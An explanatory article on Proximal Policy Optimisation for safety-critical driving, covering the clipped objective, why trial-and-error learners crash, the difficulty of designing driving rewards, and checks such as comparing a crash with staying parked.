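# Proximal Policy Optimisation for safety-critical control: modifying the reward and using human intervention

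## Background: how PPO learns and why trial and error is dangerous

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a controller by letting it act, scoring each result with a number called the reward, and making the actions that scored well more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games, where a fall or a lost life does no harm. Engineers have since applied it to driving, surgical robotics and other safety-critical work, where a bad action can injure someone or destroy something. In such work, trial and error can do harm before the controller has learned anything, and a reward that represents good driving is much harder to define than a game score.

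### The control problem

In *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2020) trained a PPO controller to move a car into the next lane before its motorway exit. They used the traffic simulator SUMO, with dense traffic and 800 metres of road before the ramp.

At each time step the controller receives the *state*, a description of the situation that in this task consists of 21 numbers. Five describe the car itself (its position, speed and acceleration along the road, and its position and speed across it), and four describe each of the four neighbouring vehicles. The controller then selects one of six *actions*. It can keep its lane, start the lane change or abort it, and in each case it can adjust its speed to the vehicle ahead in its own lane or to the one ahead in the target lane. A conventional low-level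 controller turns the action into movement, and the simulator then computes the next state and a *reward*.

Ye and colleagues built their reward from penalties. The comfort part penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The efficiency part penalises elapsed time, distance from the target lane and departure from the desired speed. The safety part gives −100 for a collision and a much smaller penalty when another vehicle comes within ten metres. At a gap of five metres, their formula gives about −0.2.

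Such a problem is called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which here is one attempt at the lane change. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: a reward *k* steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power *k*. Ye and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which reduces a penalty 100 steps away to 37% of its original size and one 300 steps away to 5%. Even a serious mistake therefore has little influence on learning if its consequences take that long to appear.

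The *policy* is the controller that PPO trains. It maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. It is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s) is the probability it gives to action *a* in state *s*. The learner tries new actions because the policy spreads probability over more than one action.

The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state *s* onwards. The *advantage* A(s, a) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*, minus V(s). It measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

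### From the policy gradient to PPO

PPO belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods, which adjust θ directly in the direction that raises the expected return. The usual estimate of that direction is

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term with ∇ is the change in parameters that would make the recorded action more likely, Â is the estimated advantage of that action, and the sum divided by N is an average over the N recorded time steps. The update raises the probability of actions that turned out better than average and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse, in proportion to the difference.

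The lane change shows why the formula uses the advantage rather than the raw return. Since every part of that reward is a penalty, even good driving earns a negative return; Ye and colleagues' trained controller averaged −38.54 in testing. A learner that weighted its actions by such returns would make every action it tried less likely, and would have to find the better ones from small differences in how much it lowered their probabilities. Subtracting the value function removes most of this noise.

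The estimate is reliable only for the policy that produced the data and policies close to it. Taking many gradient steps on the same batch reduces the amount of data needed, but Schulman and colleagues found that it often leads to destructively large changes in the policy. An earlier method, Trust Region Policy Optimisation (TRPO), explicitly limited the size of each change but required more complicated computation. PPO gets much the same effect from a small change to the objective. One round of PPO runs as follows.

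The current policy first acts for a fixed number of time steps, often in several copies of the simulator at once. The program records each state, action and reward, along with the probability the policy assigned to the action.

It then estimates an advantage for every recorded action. The standard technique is generalised advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. A second network, trained alongside the policy, approximates the value function, and from it the program computes a one-step error:

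$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the amount by which one step went better or worse than the value function predicted. Suppose that the car begins its lane change in a state valued at −20, receives a reward of −1, and arrives in a state valued at −17. The error is −1 − 16.83 + 20, or 2.17. The effects of an action may take time to show, so the estimator also adds the later errors, each with a smaller weight:

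$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the common setting λ = 0.95, the next error has a weight of 0.94. If that error is −0.2 and all later errors are zero, the advantage is roughly +2.

The parameter λ trades bias against variance. At λ = 0, the estimate uses one observed reward and relies on the value function for the rest, so it varies little but is biased wherever that function is wrong. At λ = 1, it uses all the observed rewards, so errors in the value function no longer bias it, but it varies more because it includes the randomness of every later step. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias more harmful, because a biased learner can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data, whereas more samples average out noise.

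With the advantages in hand, the program starts to change the policy. For each recorded action it tracks the *probability ratio*, the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here the new policy is the one with the current parameters θ, and the old policy is the one that collected the batch.

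The ratio starts at 1. If the old policy began the lane change with probability 0.20 and the new one does so with probability 0.30, it has risen to 1.5. PPO maximises the following *clipped objective*:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint. The clip width ε is commonly 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

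With the ratio of 1.5 and the advantage of +2, the unclipped term is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The objective uses the smaller term, 2.4, which no longer depends on θ. Its gradient is therefore zero, and this recorded action stops changing the policy. The action was good, but the policy has already moved far enough towards it based on a single batch.

If the advantage is instead −2, the terms are −3.0 and −2.4, and the smaller is the unclipped one, −3.0. This term still varies with the ratio, so the gradient remains and pushes the probability of the action back down. This correction is desirable because the action was bad and other changes to the network had accidentally made it more likely. The same logic holds when the ratio has fallen below the band.

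| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Term used | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none (zero gradient) |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | lowers the action's probability |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | raises the action's probability |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none (zero gradient) |

Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the band, but the ratio can still leave it. All the recorded actions share one set of parameters, so an update for one action can push another's ratio further out. Clipping limits how much the probabilities change between one batch and the next, regardless of whether the actions are physically safe, so it allows a small rise in the probability of swerving into an occupied lane.

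The program takes many gradient steps on this objective before it needs new data. In their robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues collected batches of 2,048 time steps, split each batch into groups of 64, and passed over it ten times, for a total of 320 gradient steps per batch. The value network learns from the same data, and many implementations add a small bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore. The program then discards the batch and uses the updated policy as the old policy in the next round.

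Schulman and colleagues tested how much clipping contributes by comparing versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks. They trained each version three times per task, for one million time steps each time, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. Penalising the distance between the old and new policies instead gave an average of 0.74 at best. With neither clip nor penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, though it was negative only because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah.

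### On-policy learning and its price

PPO is an *on-policy* method, meaning that it learns only from actions that the current policy, or one very close to it, chose. This assumption is built into the advantage, which compares an action with what the policy would do on average, and into the ratio, whose denominator is the old policy's probability of choosing the recorded action.

*Off-policy* methods can learn from actions that some other controller selected. Driving researchers often use two of these methods. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) estimates the return of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate, while Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) uses such estimates to train a policy. Both store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it repeatedly, including experience from much older versions of the controller. The distinction matters when a person takes the wheel during training,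 because the recorded action is then the person's. PPO's ratio no longer describes how that action was chosen, so the update needs a correction.

PPO also needs more data because it discards what it has collected after every round. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained PPO driving policies on 300 million samples in one simulator and 500 million in another. A car making ten decisions a second would have to drive nonstop for nearly a year to collect 300 million samples.

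*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) ranks PPO among the most popular on-policy algorithms in reinforcement learning. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) examined around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with city and motorway roads, traffic, changeable weather and simulated sensors. They attribute PPO's popularity to its stable training, its simplicity, and its good results both with short lists of actions, as in the lane change, and with continuous ones such as a steering angle. It is fair to call PPO one of the two or three standard choices in the field. The survey calls it the dominant algorithm of its kind, but lists 16 papers under PPO and 20 under DQN. PPO does not always perform best, either. In one comparison the survey cites, on merging into traffic, the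 older TRPO had the highest success rate, at 92.9%.

PPO can produce good results. In testing, Ye and colleagues' lane-change controller collided in 0.5% of cases, compared with 6.31% and 7.14% for two controllers using hand-written rules about gaps and time to collision. A more cautious gap rule eliminated collisions but completed fewer than 70% of lane changes, compared with 99.15% for the PPO controller.

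### Why an unaided learner has to crash

PPO updates its policy using only actions that have already been taken. The −100 for a collision is written into the reward program, but it affects the policy only after a collision has occurred and entered a training batch. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free learner (one that, like PPO, does not build a predictive model of its surroundings) will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action, or a similar one, and experiencing the result. They call an action catastrophic if the person overseeing the training would not accept it under any circumstances, even on the first day. For example, the overseer would tolerate a car that drives slowly while it learns, but not one that hits a pedestrian.

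Suppose a crash gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode, and the state just before it has a value of −20. The one-step error is then −100 + 20, or −80. Advantage estimation passes 54% of that error to the action ten steps earlier and under 5% to the action fifty steps earlier. The learner therefore gets a good deal of information about its last few decisions but little about the one that set up the crash, unless the value network has learned from other crashes to recognise the danger sooner. It usually needs more than one collision to learn how to avoid them.

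Training curves from the lane-change task fit this account. Collisions peaked early, while the policy was still exploring, then fell from 20% to 2% as the success rate rose to 95%. PPO alone would presumably have crashed more often, because Ye and colleagues had added a safety module that replaced actions it classed as catastrophic with safer ones during both training and testing. Their penalty for near misses should also have helped, since it lets the policy learn from close calls instead of collisions. But the policy still has to get into close calls to learn from them, and some of those become collisions.

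The harm from trial and error can continue past the early stage of training. Saunders and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games in which they declared certain outcomes catastrophic. With no oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, although in Pong the forbidden outcome was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which the ordinary game gives no reason to avoid. When the researchers gave the Pong agent a penalty larger than any score it could earn, the rate of catastrophes fell but settled above zero. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, its recent experience contained none, so the network forgot what it had learned and the agent had to repeat the mistake to learn it again. The Pong agent used A3C, an older policy-gradient method, but PPO throws away each batch after use and has no obvious protection against the same cycle.

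A theoretical result points in the same direction. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. They study a learner whose payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the payoffs. A 99.9% chance per round leaves only a 37% chance after a thousand rounds. The learner may ask a mentor who knows how to act. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class of policies that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the rate of questions can fall towards zero over time. The theorem concerns an idealised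 problem and not PPO in particular, but it suggests that an unaided learner lacks information that a cleverer update rule would not supply.

Nearly all the driving research lets the crashes happen in a simulator, which works to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Saunders and colleagues doubted in 2017 that anyone could simulate people accurately enough, especially the way they change their behaviour in response to a machine, and tasks that involve people are the ones where safety matters most. Delavari and colleagues still list the gap between simulation and road among the field's main limitations, and they note that policies trained in one simulated town or one kind of weather often fail in another. Another approach is to start from a policy that imitates human drivers. This skips the most random phase of learning, but the policy can act unsafely wherever it differs from the human,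 and further training by reinforcement can bring dangerous actions back.

Engineers have therefore changed the training in three ways. They rewrite the reward so that it steers the policy away from danger sooner, although a badly written reward can teach dangerous driving. They add a limit, such as a maximum collision rate, that the policy must stay within even if exceeding it would earn more reward. Or they have a person supervise the training, who can block an action or take the controls before harm occurs.

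## Deciding what a driving reward should measure

Before engineers can improve a driving reward, they have to decide which outcomes it should measure and how much each should count. They have no agreed answer to start from. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes four obstacles to making these choices, all of which also arise in other physical tasks.

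Driving has many *attributes*, meaning outcomes that make a drive better or worse. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to express each attribute as a number and then combine the numbers into one, because PPO learns from a single reward at each time step.

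Passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents also want different things from the car. The weight each group deserves varies between places, and even between uses of the same car. A designer could write a separate reward for each setting, or one reward that takes the setting as an input.

There is no accepted test of whether one reward is better than another. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a reward matches the interests of the people it affects. In their experience, designers train a policy, watch it drive, and consider whether the reward caused anything they dislike. This makes it hard to tell a bad reward from bad learning, since a car may crash often because it learned poorly from a good reward.

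Much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car arrives, which may take minutes or hours. Discounting makes such a distant reward count for almost nothing in decisions made early in the drive. Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane. This makes it harder to distinguish rewards for what the designers want from rewards that only help the car learn.

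### Progress, law and comfort

Progress looks like the easiest attribute to measure. An obvious choice is the share of the route that the car covers in each time step:

$$\text{progress}_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_0}$$

Here *d*<sub>t</sub> is the length of route remaining at time *t*, and *d*<sub>0</sub> is the length of the whole route. The values add up to 1 over a completed trip.

Knox and colleagues test this measure on two imaginary taxi services. One ends every trip halfway, so it always scores 0.5. The other completes half its trips, scoring 1, and cancels the rest before setting off, scoring 0, so it also averages 0.5. Most passengers would much prefer the second service, because a cancelled trip leaves them where they were, with other ways to travel.

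Rewarding only arrival would separate the two services, but it would score a drop-off one street from the destination the same as one on the hard shoulder of a motorway. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring how useful the drop-off point is to the passenger, which is probably lowest when the point is far from both the start and the destination. Usefulness also depends on facts the car rarely has, such as why the passenger is travelling. Someone going to a chemist for urgent medicine loses far more from a failed trip than someone going there for a snack.

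The natural measure of obedience to the law is the penalty for each offence, but penalties include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison, with no obvious rate for converting one into another. They also leave out harm to other people. If the designer adds that harm, the reward may count some of it twice, because the collision term may already include it. Traffic laws and their penalties also differ by region, so someone would have to encode them separately for each one.

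Comfort is even harder to measure. If a driver brakes later than the passenger would like, the passenger may be frightened because they cannot tell whether the driver has seen the hazard. If the car stops in time, the collision term does not penalise the late braking. A survey at the end of the ride might detect the fright, but people report their own experiences with bias, and a survey after every ride would be a nuisance. It is also hard to tell from a single rating which action caused the problem, because a 20-minute ride at ten decisions a second contains 12,000 decisions. Knox and colleagues suggest observing whether passengers use the service again, but that signal arrives even later and presumably also reflects the price. Neither measure accounts for pedestrians frightened by the car.

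### Combining the attributes

Most published rewards are sums of terms, often weighted. This is reasonable in principle, because if every term measures something people want and the weights are right, giving up a little of one attribute for more of another is an improvement. Knox and colleagues give the example of a fuel term, which discourages hard acceleration even though that is occasionally the way to avoid a crash. With correct weights, the term should have a negligible effect on collisions because a collision is penalised so much more heavily.

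Correct weights are hard to find for quantities in different units, and designers often settle them by trial and error. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), for example, uses PPO with a nine-term reward that has a coefficient of 3.0 for collisions and 0.05 for comfort. The ratio of 60 to 1 means little unless the reader knows how the reward measures collisions and comfort. A simpler version of the reward uses 0.5 for collisions and has no comfort term.

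Adding up rewards and penalties can also favour a crash. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car blocked by a stationary obstacle, where a human driver would wait. Suppose the car receives a penalty of 0.1 for each time step without progress and a penalty of 5 for a collision, which ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, waiting more than 50 steps then brings a larger total penalty than driving into the obstacle. A larger collision penalty makes a crash less likely but does not remove the conflict between the two penalties. Abouelazm and colleagues instead penalise risky positions before a collision occurs, and do not penalise the car for running out of time.

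A strict priority order, or lexicographic order, avoids weights. It compares two actions on the most important attribute and considers the next attribute only if they tie, so no gain in comfort can compensate for a collision. But learned estimates almost never tie exactly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a negligible gain in clearance from other vehicles can then override substantial progress, and the car may stay still. A designer can treat small differences as ties, but then has to choose a threshold for each attribute, which brings back manual tuning.

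Their own method uses a partial order, which can leave some attributes unranked against each other. It predicts the range of returns an action might produce on each attribute, and considers lower-ranked attributes when two actions are close enough on the higher-ranked ones. In CARLA, it produced more successful drives and fewer collisions than similar learners without the priority order. It still needs a tolerance for each attribute, and it selects from a fixed list of actions by their estimated returns, as DQN does. PPO cannot use the method directly because it needs a single advantage for each action.

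In their 2025 paper, Abouelazm and colleagues combine ranked priorities into a single number. They scale each term to between 0 and 1 and multiply the weight by a constant below 1 at each step down the ranking. If that constant were 0.5, progress and driving risk would have a weight of 1, speed and lane position 0.5, and comfort 0.25. Because the terms are still added together, four time steps of perfect comfort could offset one step of maximum risk. They also place progress near the top of the ranking, because a car trained with progress weighted lowest may learn never to move. At junctions without traffic lights, their reward lowered collision rates by 21% on average compared with the baseline rewards, though the new risk term may account for much of this.

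Multiplying attributes suits cases where success requires several things at once. Knox and colleagues give the example of a drive that succeeds only if the car arrives without a collision. The factors need no common unit, and if the collision factor is zero after a crash, no amount of progress can make up for it. Jaeger and colleagues use a reward of this type in CaRL, multiplying progress by penalty factors. But a scraped bumper and a death can receive the same score, because both can reduce the reward to zero. A parked car also scores zero because it makes no progress, so the reward never favours staying parked over a dangerous attempt that has some chance of arriving.

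Knox and colleagues instead propose measuring the reward in money, as the change in expected net profit across everyone the drive affects. Its terms could then be added without weights, and people could dispute each price separately. For deaths, governments already use a *value of statistical life*, which puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, that equals about 35 minutes of it. A manoeuvre that saves one minute is therefore worthwhile only if it adds a risk of death below about one in 35 million.

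This is the most transparent of the four approaches, but Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had used it to train a driving policy. Fear and inconvenience have no official price. What people will pay also depends on their income, so the reward could favour a rich passenger's convenience over a poor pedestrian's safety unless the designer corrects for it. Deaths this rare would almost never appear in a PPO training batch, so the designer would need a separate estimate of the risk to penalise the car at each step.

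Designers can also use multi-objective methods to learn a set of policies first and choose the weights afterwards. This is convenient for attributes such as fuel, whose price changes, but someone still has to choose the weights before the car drives.

### What published rewards leave out

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sort the terms of published driving rewards into four categories. They set aside a fifth group of terms that only help the learner explore or train better.

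| Category | Common measures | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fixed penalty for a collision; sometimes penalties for near misses or a short time to collision | A slow bump can cost as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed |
| Progress | Bonus for arrival; distance or speed at each step | The car can earn reward while moving away from its goal; target speeds ignore traffic and weather |
| Comfort | Penalties for strong acceleration, jerk or sharp steering | Nine papers have no comfort term; penalties for hard braking can conflict with safety |
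| Traffic rules | Rewards for lane keeping; penalties for speeding | No means of relaxing one rule when several apply |

The review lists Ye and colleagues' lane-change reward among those that simply add their terms, and objects that this gives safety and progress the same weight. That is too strong, because the size of a term acts as its weight, and Ye and colleagues penalised a collision far more heavily than a near miss. The objection holds to the extent that these sizes are arbitrary, and the review found no industry standard that defines safety in a form a reward could use.

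The largest gap is that none of the papers in the review, whether on city driving, merging, lane changes or racing, adjusts its reward to the driving context. A speed that is right on a dry, empty road can be dangerous in fog, and a car needs different priorities in a town than on a motorway. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest *reward machines*, which divide a task into stages, give each stage its own reward, and define when to switch between them. Nobody had yet built such a switching mechanism for driving, and doing so would require anticipating the relevant contexts. The review also found that published rewards consistently omit fuel efficiency and other costs.

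Some of these habits persist in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), whose reward adds four terms, for distance, speed, lane position and how the episode ends. It has no comfort term, and its speed term rises in proportion to speed, with 80 km/h as the reference maximum, regardless of traffic. Delavari and colleagues also describe a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

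What a reward includes also affects which parts of the scene the policy uses. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares three driving policies with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. The more a policy's reward concerned navigation, the more weight its network gave to the planned route, and one policy gave it twice as much weight as another. If a reward omits an attribute, the policy may therefore give too little weight to the information it needs to handle that attribute well.

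### Rewards that a model learns, writes or scores

People can recognise good driving more easily than they can define it, so researchers have tried to learn the reward from data. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from recorded human driving and searches for a reward under which that driving would be close to the best possible. *IRL-VLA* (2025) uses this technique to train a reward model, which then supplies the rewards for improving a policy first trained to imitate drivers. Other methods show people pairs of drives, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers.

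Methods that learn a reward function have traditionally learned only the weights, so the designer still has to choose the attributes. A neural network can learn the whole reward, but Knox and colleagues see no way to evaluate the result without already knowing the correct reward. They consider blind trust in a learned reward particularly unacceptable where safety is at stake.

Language models can also write the reward as program code. In *LearningFlow* (2025), one language-model agent analyses the driving task before the system generates the code, which the system later revises using success rates and data on each reward term. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) takes a similar approach with vision-language models, which process both images and text, and judges the code by how often the trained car completes its task. This automates the search for a reward but does not determine what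 the reward should measure. If success means arriving without a collision, a reward can score well without a term for comfort or for obeying the law.

Another approach uses a model to score the driving. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can measure how closely a picture of the scene resembles a sentence describing good driving. *DriveMind* (2025) notes that such a score can reward unsafe scenes that partly match the description, and that a match in meaning does not show that a manoeuvre is physically feasible. Larger vision-language models can assess a scene in more detail but are slower, so *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) computes the rewards separately from the driving, without pausing the simulator.

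In *CLIP-RLDrive*, Doroudian and Taghavifar (2024) used CLIP to modify PPO's reward for a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. They tuned CLIP on 500 images with written instructions, then gave the car a bonus whenever its action matched CLIP's suggestion. Over 100 test episodes with one other vehicle, collisions fell from 22% to 8%, but successful turns also fell, from 78% to 38%, because the car ran out of time in 54% of episodes. The same bonus raised DQN's success rate from 70% to 96%. The comparison is weak evidence about PPO in general, since training lasted only 8,000 steps, which is less than four batches in Schulman and colleagues' robot experiments. It does show that the collision rate alone would have made a controller that failed most of its turns look like an improvement.

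Language models can also be too cautious. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, had two small language models score driving steps while a DQN controller trained. In several settings, the controllers crashed less but drove more slowly than those trained without the scores. When the models drove by themselves, one avoided collisions in 94% of episodes on a simulated motorway, but its average speed was close to 20 m/s, the bottom of the scoring range. The prompt set a target of about 30 m/s where safe but also allowed slowing down when unsure, which may explain part of the caution.

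A model trained specifically to judge driving does better than general models. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to score planned paths. It judged collision safety correctly in 80.6% of cases, compared with 29.6% to 64.2% for general models, but still got about one case in five wrong. Its accuracy on legality was 97.6%, but a larger vision-language model had supplied the legality labels, so this figure measures agreement with that model rather than with the law. The labels give 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for full compliance, which treats running a red light as twice as bad as crossing a solid line.

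Chen and colleagues then used the scores to train a driving policy in a CARLA-based benchmark. Its overall driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4, while its comfort score fell from 42.9 to 19.2. A conventional rule-based reward raised the driving score further, to 55.0, and cut comfort to 14.8. Adding the model's scores for legality and for following navigation commands to the rule-based reward gave the best driving score, 57.1, and the worst comfort, 11.4. The rule-based score includes comfort, but nearly every path in the reward model's training data scored full marks for it, so the model had little chance to learn to recognise uncomfortable driving. Learned rewards, like handwritten ones, can omit what matters, and Knox and colleagues recommend applying the same eight checks to both.

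## Checking a reward function before training

The eight checks examine the reward directly, so a designer can find many faults without training a car on it. Most need only the reward formula, rough figures for trip length and speed, and some arithmetic. Knox and colleagues developed the checks while surveying 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They arbitrarily picked ten of these for close study and contacted the papers' authors to fill in missing details. The sample predates 2021, so the results describe practice before then.

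In the 2021 version of the work, failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward, and failing any of the other four is a warning to look more closely. In the 2023 journal version, failing the fifth check, because an attribute is missing, also shows a fault.

### Separating outcomes from guidance

The first check is for unsafe shaping. The designer asks whether each term in the reward measures an outcome that people want. The terms that do make up the *true reward*, while terms added to guide learning are *shaping terms*. For a self-driving taxi, a collision penalty belongs to the true reward, but a bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane is a shaping term because passengers don't value lane position for its own sake. The reward fails the check if it contains a shaping term, unless the designer has used a method that provably preserves the best policies or has given a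 convincing argument that the term is harmless.

Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping and another two arguably did. Their rewards penalised changing lanes or turning the steering wheel, for example, or gave a bonus for overtaking. Such terms can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes makes the car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely. None of the eight separated its shaping terms from its true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of those two, on a racing game, reported that its cars took poor lines partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

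The designer can fix the fault by removing the term, replacing it with a safe form of shaping, or defining the true reward and the shaping terms separately and reporting the return under each. Reporting separate returns helps distinguish a bad reward from bad learning. Only three of the eight papers reported any return.

### Comparing a crash with staying parked

For the second check, the designer chooses two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and computes the return of each. If the returns rank them in the opposite order, the reward is faulty, and the designer has to change it until the order is right. The fault is serious if people strongly prefer one drive.

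Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven came from the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards, and excluding it leaves six out of eight.

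The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gives one point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that destroys the car. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 500 points, while a parked car earns none.

### Calculating the indifference point

A reward can rank these two drives correctly and still accept a great many crashes. The third check measures how many. It adds a drive that arrives safely, and finds the probability of success, *p*, at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

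$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here *G* is the return of each drive. Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

At this probability, the car completes *p*/(1 − *p*) trips for every crash, and it also covers half a trip before the crash itself. The distance per collision is therefore

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

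The *indifference point* is the average distance between crashes at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If the car crashes more often than this, staying parked has the higher expected return. The reward function fails the check if this distance is shorter than the people affected would accept, which is usually fixed by increasing the collision penalty.

Suppose a trip is 10 km long, each kilometre earns 1 point, and a collision loses 20 points and ends the trip. A safe trip returns 10, a crash halfway returns 5 − 20 = −15, and staying parked returns 0. The reward passes the second check because −15 is less than 0. The indifference probability is (0 + 15)/(10 + 15) = 0.6. At that probability, the car completes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 trips per crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash gives 2 trips, or 20 km per collision. This matches the reward, since 20 km of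 driving earns the 20 points that a collision loses.

With a penalty of 4, a crash halfway returns 5 − 4 = 1, while staying parked returns 0. Setting off is therefore better even if a crash halfway is certain, so there is no indifference point.

The table compares this example with four of the published rewards. The returns for those four come from Knox and colleagues, with one correction. Their appendix lists the return for the LeTS-Drive crash as −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and only the second value produces their final figure of 1.02 km.

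| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, penalty of 20 | −15 | 0 | 10 | 20 km per collision |
| Example, penalty of 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 | none; the crash beats parking |
| CARLA (2017), 1 km route | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none; the crash beats parking |
| Roundabout task in CARLA (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | none; the crash beats parking |
| Crossing a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km per collision |
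| LeTS-Drive, driving in a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km per collision |

Of the nine rewards, only those in the last two rows passed the second check. Knox and colleagues also estimated how far US drivers travel per police-reported collision. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- to 17-year-old. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive, would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as that driver.

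The comparison is rough because the estimate for the drunk teenager simply multiplies the ordinary risk for that age group by 37, and police reports miss many minor collisions. The two tasks that passed the second check also take place on short stretches of difficult road, where a human driver would have more collisions per kilometre than on an average journey. But even the strictest reward would be acceptable only if these problems accounted for a factor of 2,000.

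That factor implies that the drunk teenager drives around 2,000 km per collision. In the 10 km example, the indifference point in kilometres equals the collision penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. The penalty would therefore have to rise from 20 to about 2,000 to match the drunk teenager, and to about 75,000 to match a sober driver of the same age.

These calculations ignore discounting, which Knox and colleagues treat as an aid to learning and not as part of what people want from a drive. In a later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists discounting as a separate cause of misalignment, and the 10 km example shows why. Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s and makes ten decisions a second, so it covers a metre and earns 0.001 points at each step. The crash comes after 5,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is worth practically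 nothing at the start of the trip, while the progress is worth about 0.1. The trip that ends in a crash therefore has a higher discounted return than staying parked, even though the reward passes the second check. PPO can still teach the car to brake when a collision is near, but the penalty has almost no effect on whether the car learns to refuse a trip that is likely to end in one. The comparison is worth repeating with the discount factor that the training will use.

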